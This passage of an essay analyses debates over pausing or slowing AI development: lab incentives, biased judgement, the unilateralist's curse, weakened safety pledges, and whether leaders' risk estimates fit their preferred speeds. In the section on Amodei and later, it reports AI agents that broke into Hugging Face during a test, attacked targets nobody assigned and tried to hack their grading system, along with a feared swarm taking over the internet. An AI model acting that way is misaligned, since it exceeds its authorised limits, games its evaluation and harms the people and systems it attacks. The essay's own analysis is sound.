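In 2023, the opponent of long pauses mentioned above put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would hold advanced AI back by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen:

- Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning.
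- They could keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.
- They could regulate so strictly that hardly anyone builds. It is legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He thought a pause would probably be extended, partly because nobody can prove an AI is safe, which was also Decker's reason, and partly because a longer pause makes the jump afterwards more frightening. But he also listed moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the American one of 2014 on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

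Bostrom suggests that psychology could lead to the same result. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off, and a government might similarly decide every year that this isn't the year to launch. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. A leading company that pauses alone is unlikely to delay too long, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. So a global pause, which would satisfy Ben by removing the careless rival, is also the kind most likely to last too long.

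A permanent ban would be hard to maintain, though. In November 2026 the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If he is right, a permanent ban is less likely to happen by accident, since most countries don't have that kind of surveillance.

A newer version of the fear is about money rather than law. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to two basic causes, cheaper chips and growing investment. It argues that investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be difficult to restart after a pause. The essay concludes that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little funding, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

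An AI winter would slow progress a lot but not end it. If budgets stayed frozen, computing power would still grow as chips got cheaper, but at Epoch AI's rates it would take about four years to grow as much as it now does in one. Better methods would shorten that. The fear of a winter is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang, since the overhang is largest if investors return all at once.

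Three weeks before that essay, Grace had argued the opposite, that people would take up such a valuable technology again. She also thinks that people who fear a permanent stop treat present-day society as much more capable of acting than future societies, as if it were worth a huge sacrifice to have the decision made now. Nuclear power is some evidence against her, since it shows that a useful technology can stall in one country for decades. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and other countries kept building reactors. Superintelligence might have no such substitute, which would make the pressure to resume much stronger.

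Even if Grace is right, her argument will reassure some people more than others. On the impersonal view, a century-long pause does little harm if humanity survives it and then resumes developing AI. For people alive today, it is almost as bad as a permanent stop, because nearly all of them would die before it ended.

People who hold the impersonal view have more reason to fear a permanent stop. Suppose a pause would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points but had a 15% chance of becoming permanent. If nearly everything good about the future required superintelligence, never building it would be about as bad as extinction, and the pause would do more harm than good. If humanity could achieve half as much without it, the expected loss would be equivalent to 7.5 points of extinction risk, and the pause would be worthwhile.

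### Whether AI successors would count

So far, we have assumed that losing humanity means losing the future. But some people think that AI systems that replaced humans could have valuable lives and projects of their own. Häggström calls those who favour such a replacement "successionists" and acknowledges that Bostrom isn't one of them.

This belief weakens the case for delay even among people whose forecasts stay the same. Suppose someone thinks a future run by AI successors would be half as good as a human one. An AI takeover then destroys half the value of the future instead of all of it, so on the impersonal view a year's delay has to remove 0.2 points of risk, rather than 0.1, to be worth it. The belief has much less support on the person-affecting view, because the people who would be replaced already exist and most of the successors don't.

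The main objection is that an AI could be extremely capable without having anything worth valuing. It might have no experiences at all, or it might fill the universe with something pointless, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance. Someone who hopes for worthy successors therefore has a reason of their own to slow down. If those successors could flourish for a billion years, they would lose almost nothing if people first spent a few decades learning whether they would be conscious and what they would care about.

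## Trust in one's own laboratory, incentives and biased judgement

Many of the people best placed to estimate these risks work for the companies concerned. Ben opposes the slowdown because he puts the careful developer's risk at 20% and the rival's at 30%. Suppose he works for the careful developer and has unknowingly underestimated its risk by 4 percentage points and overestimated the rival's by 3. With the corrected figures of 24% and 27%, the total risk is 24.9% at the current speed and 24.6% after the slowdown. He should then support the slowdown, even if he is right about the race and what a year's work achieves.

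Real arguments for continuing often depend on the same comparison. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon attributed this to their theory that no rival would act as responsibly.

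A company that says "We are the careful ones" can mean that it is more careful than its rivals or that it is careful enough. Outside graders give some support to the first claim and very little to the second. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+ overall against a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company got better than a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

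### Where the belief comes from

Staff may believe their company is careful because they see things outsiders don't, such as failed tests, near misses and arguments over whether to release a model. They usually know much less about rivals, and hear about their accidents in the news without seeing most of their precautions. Coxon, unusually, has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so he agreed that people at Anthropic understood the danger better. He still concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

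Selection could produce the same belief without anyone's judgement being biased. Suppose 100 researchers consider joining a company, and the 50 who think it is careful enough join. Ten of them later change their minds and resign. A survey of the remaining staff would find that all 40 trust the company, even though only 80% of those who have worked there and 40% of the original 100 do.

Something like this probably happens at Anthropic, since Amodei says many recruits chose it for its responsible practices. Several safety researchers also left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. But many worried people stay. After Coxon's post, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote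 that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. These admissions, awkward shortly before a share offering, suggest that Anthropic's staff don't play down the danger, though they could still overrate their company's ability to handle it.

Money is the most obvious reason for suspicion. Anthropic went public in November, when investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives the company's value as $1.5 trillion. An employee with a thousandth of a percent of the company would have $15 million in shares, and a decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them $1.5 million. Martin thinks the market's reaction is a strong incentive against slowing down. However, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay to its next training run, so investors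 don't always punish caution. Employees also have a personal reason to be cautious, since a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else.

People also tend to overrate groups they belong to, even when no money is involved. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Main reason for the belief | What outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | People who have worked at several companies agree on which is the most careful, and still think so after leaving |
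| Selection | Recruits already trusted the company when they applied, and those who stop trusting it resign |
| Financial stake | Staff with more shares trust the company more, and trust it less after selling |
| Overrating one's own group | Staff at every company think theirs is the most careful, whether or not they own shares |

Nobody seems to have collected evidence on whether staff at each of the five American frontier developers believe their own company is the most careful. If they all did, at least four of the five groups would be wrong.

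### What experiments show about interested judgement

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion one wants by scrutinising the evidence for it less closely. It doesn't require dishonesty. A related tendency, self-serving bias, leads people to judge what is fair or likely in ways that favour themselves.

In one experiment, people imagined a job on which one person worked seven hours for $25 and another worked ten hours. Those who imagined working ten hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for themselves. Those who imagined working seven thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker about $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and people leaned towards the one that favoured them.

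In another set of experiments, researchers gave students 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The students took one side or the other and predicted what a real judge had awarded. Each side's predictions and views on a fair settlement favoured its own case. The more biased the students were, the more often they failed to settle.

Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, randomly assigning them to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. Random assignment rules out selection and inside knowledge, so if the two sides disagree after reading the same file, their roles must be the cause.

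Even a small bias can matter. Errors of only 3 or 4 points were enough to lead Ben to the wrong answer. An employee also makes many such judgements, and small biases in the same direction add up.

The pay experiment suggests looking for bias in how an AI company chooses to judge the risk of a new model. The company can consider the total risk the model creates, or how much the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Both standards are reasonable, but a company using the second is much more likely to conclude that it may continue. A company that switches from the first to the second when the first would cost it money may be entirely sincere.

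### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased developers who want only what is best for humanity can, as a group, make a dangerous decision too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one of several people can act for everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best.

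Suppose five developers are each considering a dangerous step, such as letting a model train its successor without supervision, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. Whether anyone takes the step depends on the most optimistic developer. If financial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 15%, the chance that at least one goes ahead would rise to 56%.

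Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the developer that takes a dangerous step first has probably underestimated the danger. A company willing to do what its competitors won't should therefore trust its own judgement a little less.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. One way to apply it is to require several developers to agree. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous:

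| Developers who must judge the step safe | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance of blocking a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A second opinion removes about four-fifths of the danger with almost no downside. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer then decides.

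These figures depend on the developers making independent mistakes, but developers read the same research and run similar tests. Suppose half of each developer's 10% chance of error came from a blind spot they all shared. The chance that at least one would take the dangerous step would fall to 27.5%, but the chance that a majority would approve it would rise from 0.9% to about 5%, because voting doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone makes.

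One objection is that sensible people don't simply follow their own judgement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that your decision matters only if nobody else has acted, and that their restraint is evidence you may have missed something. In its example, 15 people each have private evidence that is right 75% of the time. If they all acted on their own evidence, somebody would almost certainly take a harmful step. If they allowed for one another's restraint, each person with favourable evidence would act only about 15% of the time. The chance of harm would then be about 43%, while a majority vote would cut it to under 2%.

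But this assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. A competitor may see a rival's hesitation as a chance to get ahead rather than as a warning.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have helped on balance in the past. This record is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, especially not to resignations like Coxon's, which others can answer or ignore. It is much less reassuring about a step that could kill everyone. The curse also gives less reason to distrust a company that stops alone, because its decision doesn't stop anyone else.

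### Safety promises kept, weakened and dropped

Whether a company has kept its past promises is partial evidence of how careful it is. From 2023, Anthropic's policy was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

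Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's revised policy kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and promised a report on overall risk every three to six months. Anthropic turned a tougher security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Its reason was a version of the replacement argument.

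The old commitment was always weaker than it looked. A footnote originally let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. A later version let it do so if a rival was merely about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments. Given the footnote, it may not have broken their literal terms. But it gave up the promise because of competition, and a promise to pause is needed most when competition makes pausing hard.

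Anthropic also changed its limit on AI that does AI research. The old policy required the company to explain in writing how it had made the risk acceptable if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new threshold is a model that could produce two years of progress in one, and Anthropic no longer promises the written explanation. Three months later, Claude was writing most of the code the company merged. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but Anthropic seems to have removed the old limit as its models were getting closer to it.

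Other companies have done similar things. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four companies below all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They have also made some improvements:

| Company | Kept or improved | Problems besides the pause pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existing safeguards, detailed safety policy, regular risk reports | Weaker promises on future security |
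| OpenAI | Strong outside testing | Leaders can overrule the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Policy now covers misalignment, manipulation and models used internally | Unclear who can halt a model without top executives |
| Meta | More detailed safety policy | No established way to audit compliance |

The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post, adds that OpenAI has a clause letting it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen all their policies at once.

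The companies can point to sacrifices too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The institute's index covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it leaves out the summer's pauses in training. Anthropic paused after it had dropped its promise to do so. OpenAI soon returned to frontier training after its own pause. It told reporters that on 28 August, less than six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

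The share offerings are mixed evidence as well. In September, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. The delay could be a real sacrifice, but Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the offering was already slipping towards 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took this as a sign of how far Amodei's concern went.

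OpenAI's nonprofit parent also appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to its board on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card (2026)*, a page by critics of the company, notes that a 2025 agreement with California gave the nonprofit a year to add a director who served only on its board, and that it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Even with Christiano, only two of the 11 directors don't also sit on the for-profit company's board. Because OpenAI had to add a director, the appointment is weak evidence of its priorities, though the choice of someone so worried about AI is slightly stronger evidence.

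### Interested people can be right

Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. A drug company has a financial interest in finding that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. If Chinese developers really would be much less careful, Anthropic's staff are right about that even though they own shares in the company.

People can also suspect a company of seeking profit whether it keeps building AI or calls for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists ways a slowdown could help the leading companies. It might delay stricter laws, make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up, and give the leaders time to earn back what they have spent. It would also give them an excuse if progress were stalling anyway.

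Critics have incentives too. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's graders share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which got a failing grade, says the institute's index penalises open models. Writers who warn of disaster can gain readers, donations and influence, and may find it hard to admit that a company has improved.

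Accusations about motives can also make disagreement harder to resolve. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting AI progress to stop while publicly backing milder policies, and called this "lying for personal gain". One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another suspected that many of the accused didn't believe progress should stop, and worried that critics would treat real disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe have a point that the public can't weigh experts' opinions if the experts keep them quiet, but nobody can tell from a person's silence whether they are hiding an opinion, or which one.

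### Tests that don't require reading motives

Outsiders can judge a company's care without knowing what its staff really think, for example by comparing its behaviour with limits it wrote down beforehand. The limits have to be measurable, and someone outside the company should decide when it has reached them. Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any limit a company judges for itself has this serious weakness, but using an outside judge would fix it without scrapping the limit.

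Outside evaluators could do this if they had enough access. Anthropic's February policy required outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had removed a significant part of the report. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body to test models before deployment. The talks began before Coxon resigned, so they weren't just a response to the bad publicity.

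Evaluators could also test for favouritism by asking staff at all the companies to grade descriptions of each company's safety practices, with and without the company's name. If Anthropic's staff ranked Anthropic first only when they could see the name, they would probably be overrating their own group. If staff at OpenAI and Google also ranked Anthropic first without seeing its name, its claim to be the careful one would look much stronger.

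An outsider can learn much more about whether a company is careful from a sacrifice it makes than from a statement. As a rough illustration, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careful, and that a careful company would call itself careful 95% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. Hearing the claim then raises the outsider's estimate only to 51%. If a careful company would accept a six-month delay 30% of the time and a careless one only 5% of the time, seeing the delay raises the estimate to 86%. A delay that the company needed anyway for technical reasons is much weaker evidence.

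Another test is whether people's conclusions change when their interests do. In February, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, partly because it feared falling behind. By November, when it had one of the two strongest public models, it was asking for a law to limit how fast everyone builds AI. Such a law would suit a company that is ahead. If Anthropic later fell behind and still wanted the law, that would be good evidence that it wasn't just protecting its lead.

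Researchers could apply the same test to staff by asking them confidentially, before and after they sell their shares, how careful their company is. Asking people who resign is less informative, because losing trust in the company may be why they left. An employee who sells shares to buy a house loses a financial stake without necessarily having changed their mind about the company. If such employees still trusted the company as much after selling, money probably wasn't the main reason they trusted it.

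## Public figures whose risk estimates seem to clash with the speed they favour

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI. A risk estimate and a preferred speed rarely contradict each other, because the preferred speed also depends on many other beliefs. A pair of facts like this therefore doesn't prove that someone disbelieves their own warnings, though people often take it as proof.

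### What would count as a contradiction

Two statements are inconsistent if no plausible set of beliefs about rivals, extra time, misuse, power and the harms of delay makes both reasonable. "The risk is 20%, and we should go faster" could be consistent, for example if the speaker thinks a slowdown would let less careful rivals take the lead. But if the speaker also says that a year's worldwide slowdown would cut the risk to 10%, that every rival would join, and that any other harm from it would be equivalent to at most 2 percentage points of risk, then by their own figures the slowdown would leave everyone better off by the equivalent of at least 8 points, and they contradict themselves if they still oppose it.

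Someone who rejects a slowdown in January and asks for one in September has changed their mind, which is reasonable if they learned something in between. Someone who says their company should stop building AI even if its rivals don't, and then keeps building it, has consistent beliefs but isn't acting on them. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who wants all companies to stop together and keeps building until they do.

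The test is easy to pass, because an outsider can nearly always think of a belief that would reconcile two statements. Passing means more if the person has expressed that belief.

Here is what seven well-known people have said:

| Person | Estimate in their own words | Speed they have favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% (podcast, 2023) and 25% (Axios event, September 2025) that things go very badly | January 2026: substantial slowing is untenable. September 2026: slow down, but don't halt |
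| Sam Altman | No figure; superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival (blog post, February 2015) | February 2023: sooner, for a gentler transition. September 2026: pace the frontier |
| Elon Musk | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity (conference, March 2024) | March 2023: pause for six months. September 2026: agrees with Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis | No figure; the risk is above zero and probably not negligible (podcast, July 2025) | January 2026: would support a pause if everyone joined. September 2026: Amodei's direction is right |
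| Paul Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover, 46% for humanity irreversibly harming its future soon after building powerful AI (online post, April 2023) | October 2023: slower, ideally through a global pause |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% for human extinction within 30 years (BBC radio, December 2024) | May 2023: a pause is unrealistic. October 2025: prohibit superintelligence for now |
| Jensen Huang | 0% that AI ends the world by 2030 (CBS, September 2026) | As fast as possible |

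These estimates aren't comparable. Christiano's two figures come from the same post, and the second is twice the first because it covers more ways for things to go wrong. Amodei's 2023 range included people misusing AI as well as AI escaping control, so we can't infer much from it about how hard he thinks alignment is. Huang's figure covers only the period up to 2030.

### Amodei between January and September

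In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In September he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly.

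The change seems to have come after January. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz judged the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, by June Amodei was complaining that AI moved far faster than political institutions could, and Anthropic was calling for binding audits of frontier models. Anthropic also said that month that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did.

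The two essays are closer than those phrases suggest, because in both Amodei accepts a slowdown that fits within the democracies' lead and rejects a longer one. In January, he also described a path to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. His September plan would use the lead to slow down too, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

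Still, asking for a slowdown is a real change from calling it untenable. Three beliefs could have moved.

In January, Amodei denied that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but called it a real risk that was not trivial to fix. In November he still thought people could build AI safely and make the risks very small, but his view of current models had worsened. He described the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a fanatical collective that attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, even if it was no more misaligned.

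So he came to see the danger as closer, but there is little sign that he now thinks the underlying problem is harder. That belief by itself wouldn't have changed his view on speed, just as adding the same number of points to every developer's risk didn't change Ana's or Ben's.

Amodei thinks today's models make extra time useful. That view explains why he rejected a pause in 2023, but not why he changed his mind in 2026, because in January of that year he already wanted to use a lead for careful work.

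The time may have begun running out faster. He wrote that recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI since about the summer. At a San Francisco conference on 15 September, he said he was surprised that such speed was possible, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Jeong, 2026). He can't have been surprised by the process itself, though, since in January he thought AI might be building its next generation on its own within one or two years.

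He also told the conference that people were getting only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value, so development and sales could keep growing under pacing. If that is right, people would lose less from a slowdown than it seems, because customers can still gain a lot from the models they already have.

**Whether others would follow**

Amodei's view of China has hardly changed. Anthropic argued this year that democracies must lead in AI, and in November he repeated that authoritarian states must not build it first.

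He had better grounds for optimism about American rivals. In January he lamented that policymakers had rejected even simple measures. The staff letter, Pachocki's call for restraint and the companies' talks about a standards body all came later, and any of them could reasonably have raised his estimate. But he gives two reasons for changing his mind, self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach, and both are about danger. His rivals' endorsements of the essay can't be the reason either, because they came after he published it, although he may have expected them.

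By his own account, the main change was that the danger had come closer. In the January essay, he gave a "decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be justified, once there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that could address it. He can fairly say that the summer provided the evidence, and his 25% estimate need not have changed.

Two things remain unexplained. The first is how a slowdown could work, since Amodei objected in January that it wouldn't. Evidence of danger mostly shows why people should want a slowdown. It makes one more feasible only if it also frightens rivals and governments into cooperating. That may well have happened in the United States, but it isn't one of the two reasons Amodei gives.

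The second is the amount of time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the American lead is probably well short of that. American developers could take that long and stay ahead if export controls widen the lead, if Chinese developers slow down when they have less to copy, or if China agrees to slow as well. Amodei favours export controls and wants to try for an agreement, so his position is consistent, but it depends on at least one of these three things happening.

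In November, even while asking for a law to limit the speed of AI development, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His high estimate of the risk is compatible with opposing a pause because of his other stated beliefs, which are that the benefits of AI are very large, that authoritarian states would keep building it during a pause, and that the size of the risk depends on how people build it.

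Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, calls the steps Anthropic took alone in September modest. That is fair, since letting in evaluators doesn't slow anything by itself. But such modest steps would be evidence of Amodei acting against his stated view only if he had said that Anthropic should slow down alone.

### What his rivals agreed to

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but they didn't all agree to the same thing:

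| Person | Response on 12 September | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, about an hour after the essay | "Dario is right" | None |
| Altman, two and a half hours after | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Hassabis, nine hours after | The direction is correct, but the details need working through | None |

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far any of the companies would go. None of the three responses specified what rate of progress would be slow enough, so each was compatible with a delay of two weeks or two years.

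**Altman** had a reason to build a technology he feared before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later disclosed in court, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. This is the replacement argument, which is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. His 2023 overhang argument gave him another reason to move quickly.

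Altman's company, OpenAI, changed its position quickly in 2026. Its reply to the July staff letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) recalls that in August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Seven weeks after the staff letter, Altman wrote that the industry needed to pace now. The Hugging Face breach can't fully explain the change, because OpenAI had disclosed it a week before the letter. But Altman could have learned a good deal in those seven weeks, since METR's investigation of the breach came out in late August and AI research had sped up over the summer.

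It is also unclear what pacing means for OpenAI in practice. When Altman wrote his post, the company was about two weeks into training a much more powerful model. That is consistent with pacing, which allows training to continue, but without a stated rate nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is going more slowly than it otherwise would.

**Musk** looks the most inconsistent of these figures because he signed the letter and founded xAI, but the dates and the letter's wording weaken the case. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he had already decided to compete when he signed. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker. The company therefore doesn't seem to have done what the letter asked others not to do.

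At xAI's launch in July 2023, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Someone who wants a joint pause but doesn't expect one can enter the race without contradicting themselves. In March 2024, Musk put the risk at 10% or 20% and said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, which is a second reason to build.

However, the first reason works only if xAI makes the race safer. In most versions of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team raises the danger. Musk would have to believe that xAI is considerably more careful than the companies it might beat, or that its example improves them, and he didn't address this in his three-word comment in September. Berkowitz also notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Selling computing power to a rival can fit with wanting frontier AI to advance more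 slowly if the rival uses it to serve customers, but fits less well if the rival trains bigger models with it.

Of these figures, **Hassabis** has views on risk and speed that seem to clash the least. He declines to give a number for the risk because he thinks it would suggest more precision than anyone has. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also stopped, and he said he thought so. He kept building without such an agreement and then backed a proposal for coordination, which is consistent with favouring a slowdown only if others join. He hasn't said which of the proposal's details need work, and these could include how much to slow down.

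### Huang's dissent

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. On 18 September he told CBS News that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

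His estimate and his preferred speed fit together, and he stated the belief that connects them. Speaking after Amodei at the San Francisco conference, he said that safety was the top priority but was an engineering problem, and that there didn't have to be a trade-off between speed and safety. He said companies could manage the risks with good enough test environments and hold back any product they hadn't shown to be safe. Jeong reports that he saw no need for new laws because the market was already keeping companies in check.

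If speed doesn't reduce safety, slowing down delays the benefits without making AI any safer. Huang doesn't need the argument about China, since he would go fast regardless of what others do. He and Amodei could agree completely about rivals and still want different speeds, because Amodei thinks safety work needs more time than fast development allows.

The earlier advice is harder to reconcile with the new position, which Dina calls its opposite. The two can be compatible if Huang means that each company should judge whether it is in control of its own AI and ignore how fast its competitors are moving. By that rule, Nvidia could carry on, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have to slow down, since both had recently reported agents taking actions that nobody authorised. Huang would then disagree with Amodei only about whether companies that feel in control should slow down too.

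A bigger problem with Huang's reliance on testing is that a test can itself do damage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so holding back the product would not have prevented the break-in. He could reply that a better-engineered test environment would have contained the models. That may be true, but developers would then have to do the engineering before they build the more capable model, and Amodei is asking for time to do that sort of work.

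A probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend, because under the usual rule for updating beliefs, a person who starts at zero stays there whatever evidence appears. Huang probably means that the chance is too small to matter. His figure covers only the period up to 2030, so it doesn't show that he would give a low p(doom) for the century. Someone could agree with him about 2030 and still want to slow down now if they thought a rushed decade would make the next one more dangerous.

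Parekh writes that Amodei and Huang have also disagreed all year about China and open models. Those disputes are partly separate from the one about speed, but export controls connect them. Amodei wants the controls to protect the lead that he proposes to use for a slowdown, and someone who sees no use for a slowdown has less reason to want that extra time.

### High estimates without support for a pause

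Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. His 2023 risk estimates are high by most standards, and that year he also explained in detail which slowdowns he thought would help.

He wrote that AI was advancing too fast. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, with limits on making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce the risk significantly. But it would also have large drawbacks, and he thought governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no limits on hardware, would have more ambiguous effects, because it could create a hardware overhang and push work to countries with laxer rules.

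His 22% estimate and his doubts about a Western pause are consistent given the rest of his reasoning, though someone who saw only those two might think he wasn't taking his own number seriously. His estimate is more than three years old, however, and joining a board doesn't show what speed he wants now. A director could push for a slower pace from inside or believe that OpenAI should keep up with its rivals.

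Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He didn't sign that year's pause letter because, he said, people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did, and it would be very hard to verify what anyone was doing. This belief about rivals gives someone who fears extinction a good reason to oppose a pause.

In October 2025 he did sign a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The two positions are partly compatible because the statement asks for a ban on one kind of AI, ideally everywhere, while the 2023 letter asked companies to stop at once. But a ban has to last longer than a six-month pause, so it needs verification even more. As with Amodei, his fear of the technology explains why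 he would want such a ban, but not why he thinks it could work.

Scott Alexander, whose p(doom) is close to 20%, wants a global pause but opposes careful companies pausing on their own. A survey that asked only whether they supported "a pause" would make all three men's views look contradictory.

### Low estimates with support for slowing

People who give low risk estimates but favour slowing down get less attention. In the online exchange about concentrated power, the person who wanted a well-timed slowdown put the chance of AI directly causing extinction within 30 years at only about 6%. Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at 0.75% a year. At that rate, removing all of a 6% risk would justify up to eight years of delay for people alive today, and removing a quarter of it would justify up to two. So someone whose estimate is low compared with Christiano's can still have good reason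 to want a slowdown.

Some people's case for slowing down doesn't depend on extinction risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, signed the 2023 letter. He wrote at the time that his immediate worry was mediocre AI, unreliable but widely used, spreading misinformation and helping criminals, rather than superintelligent machines beyond human control.

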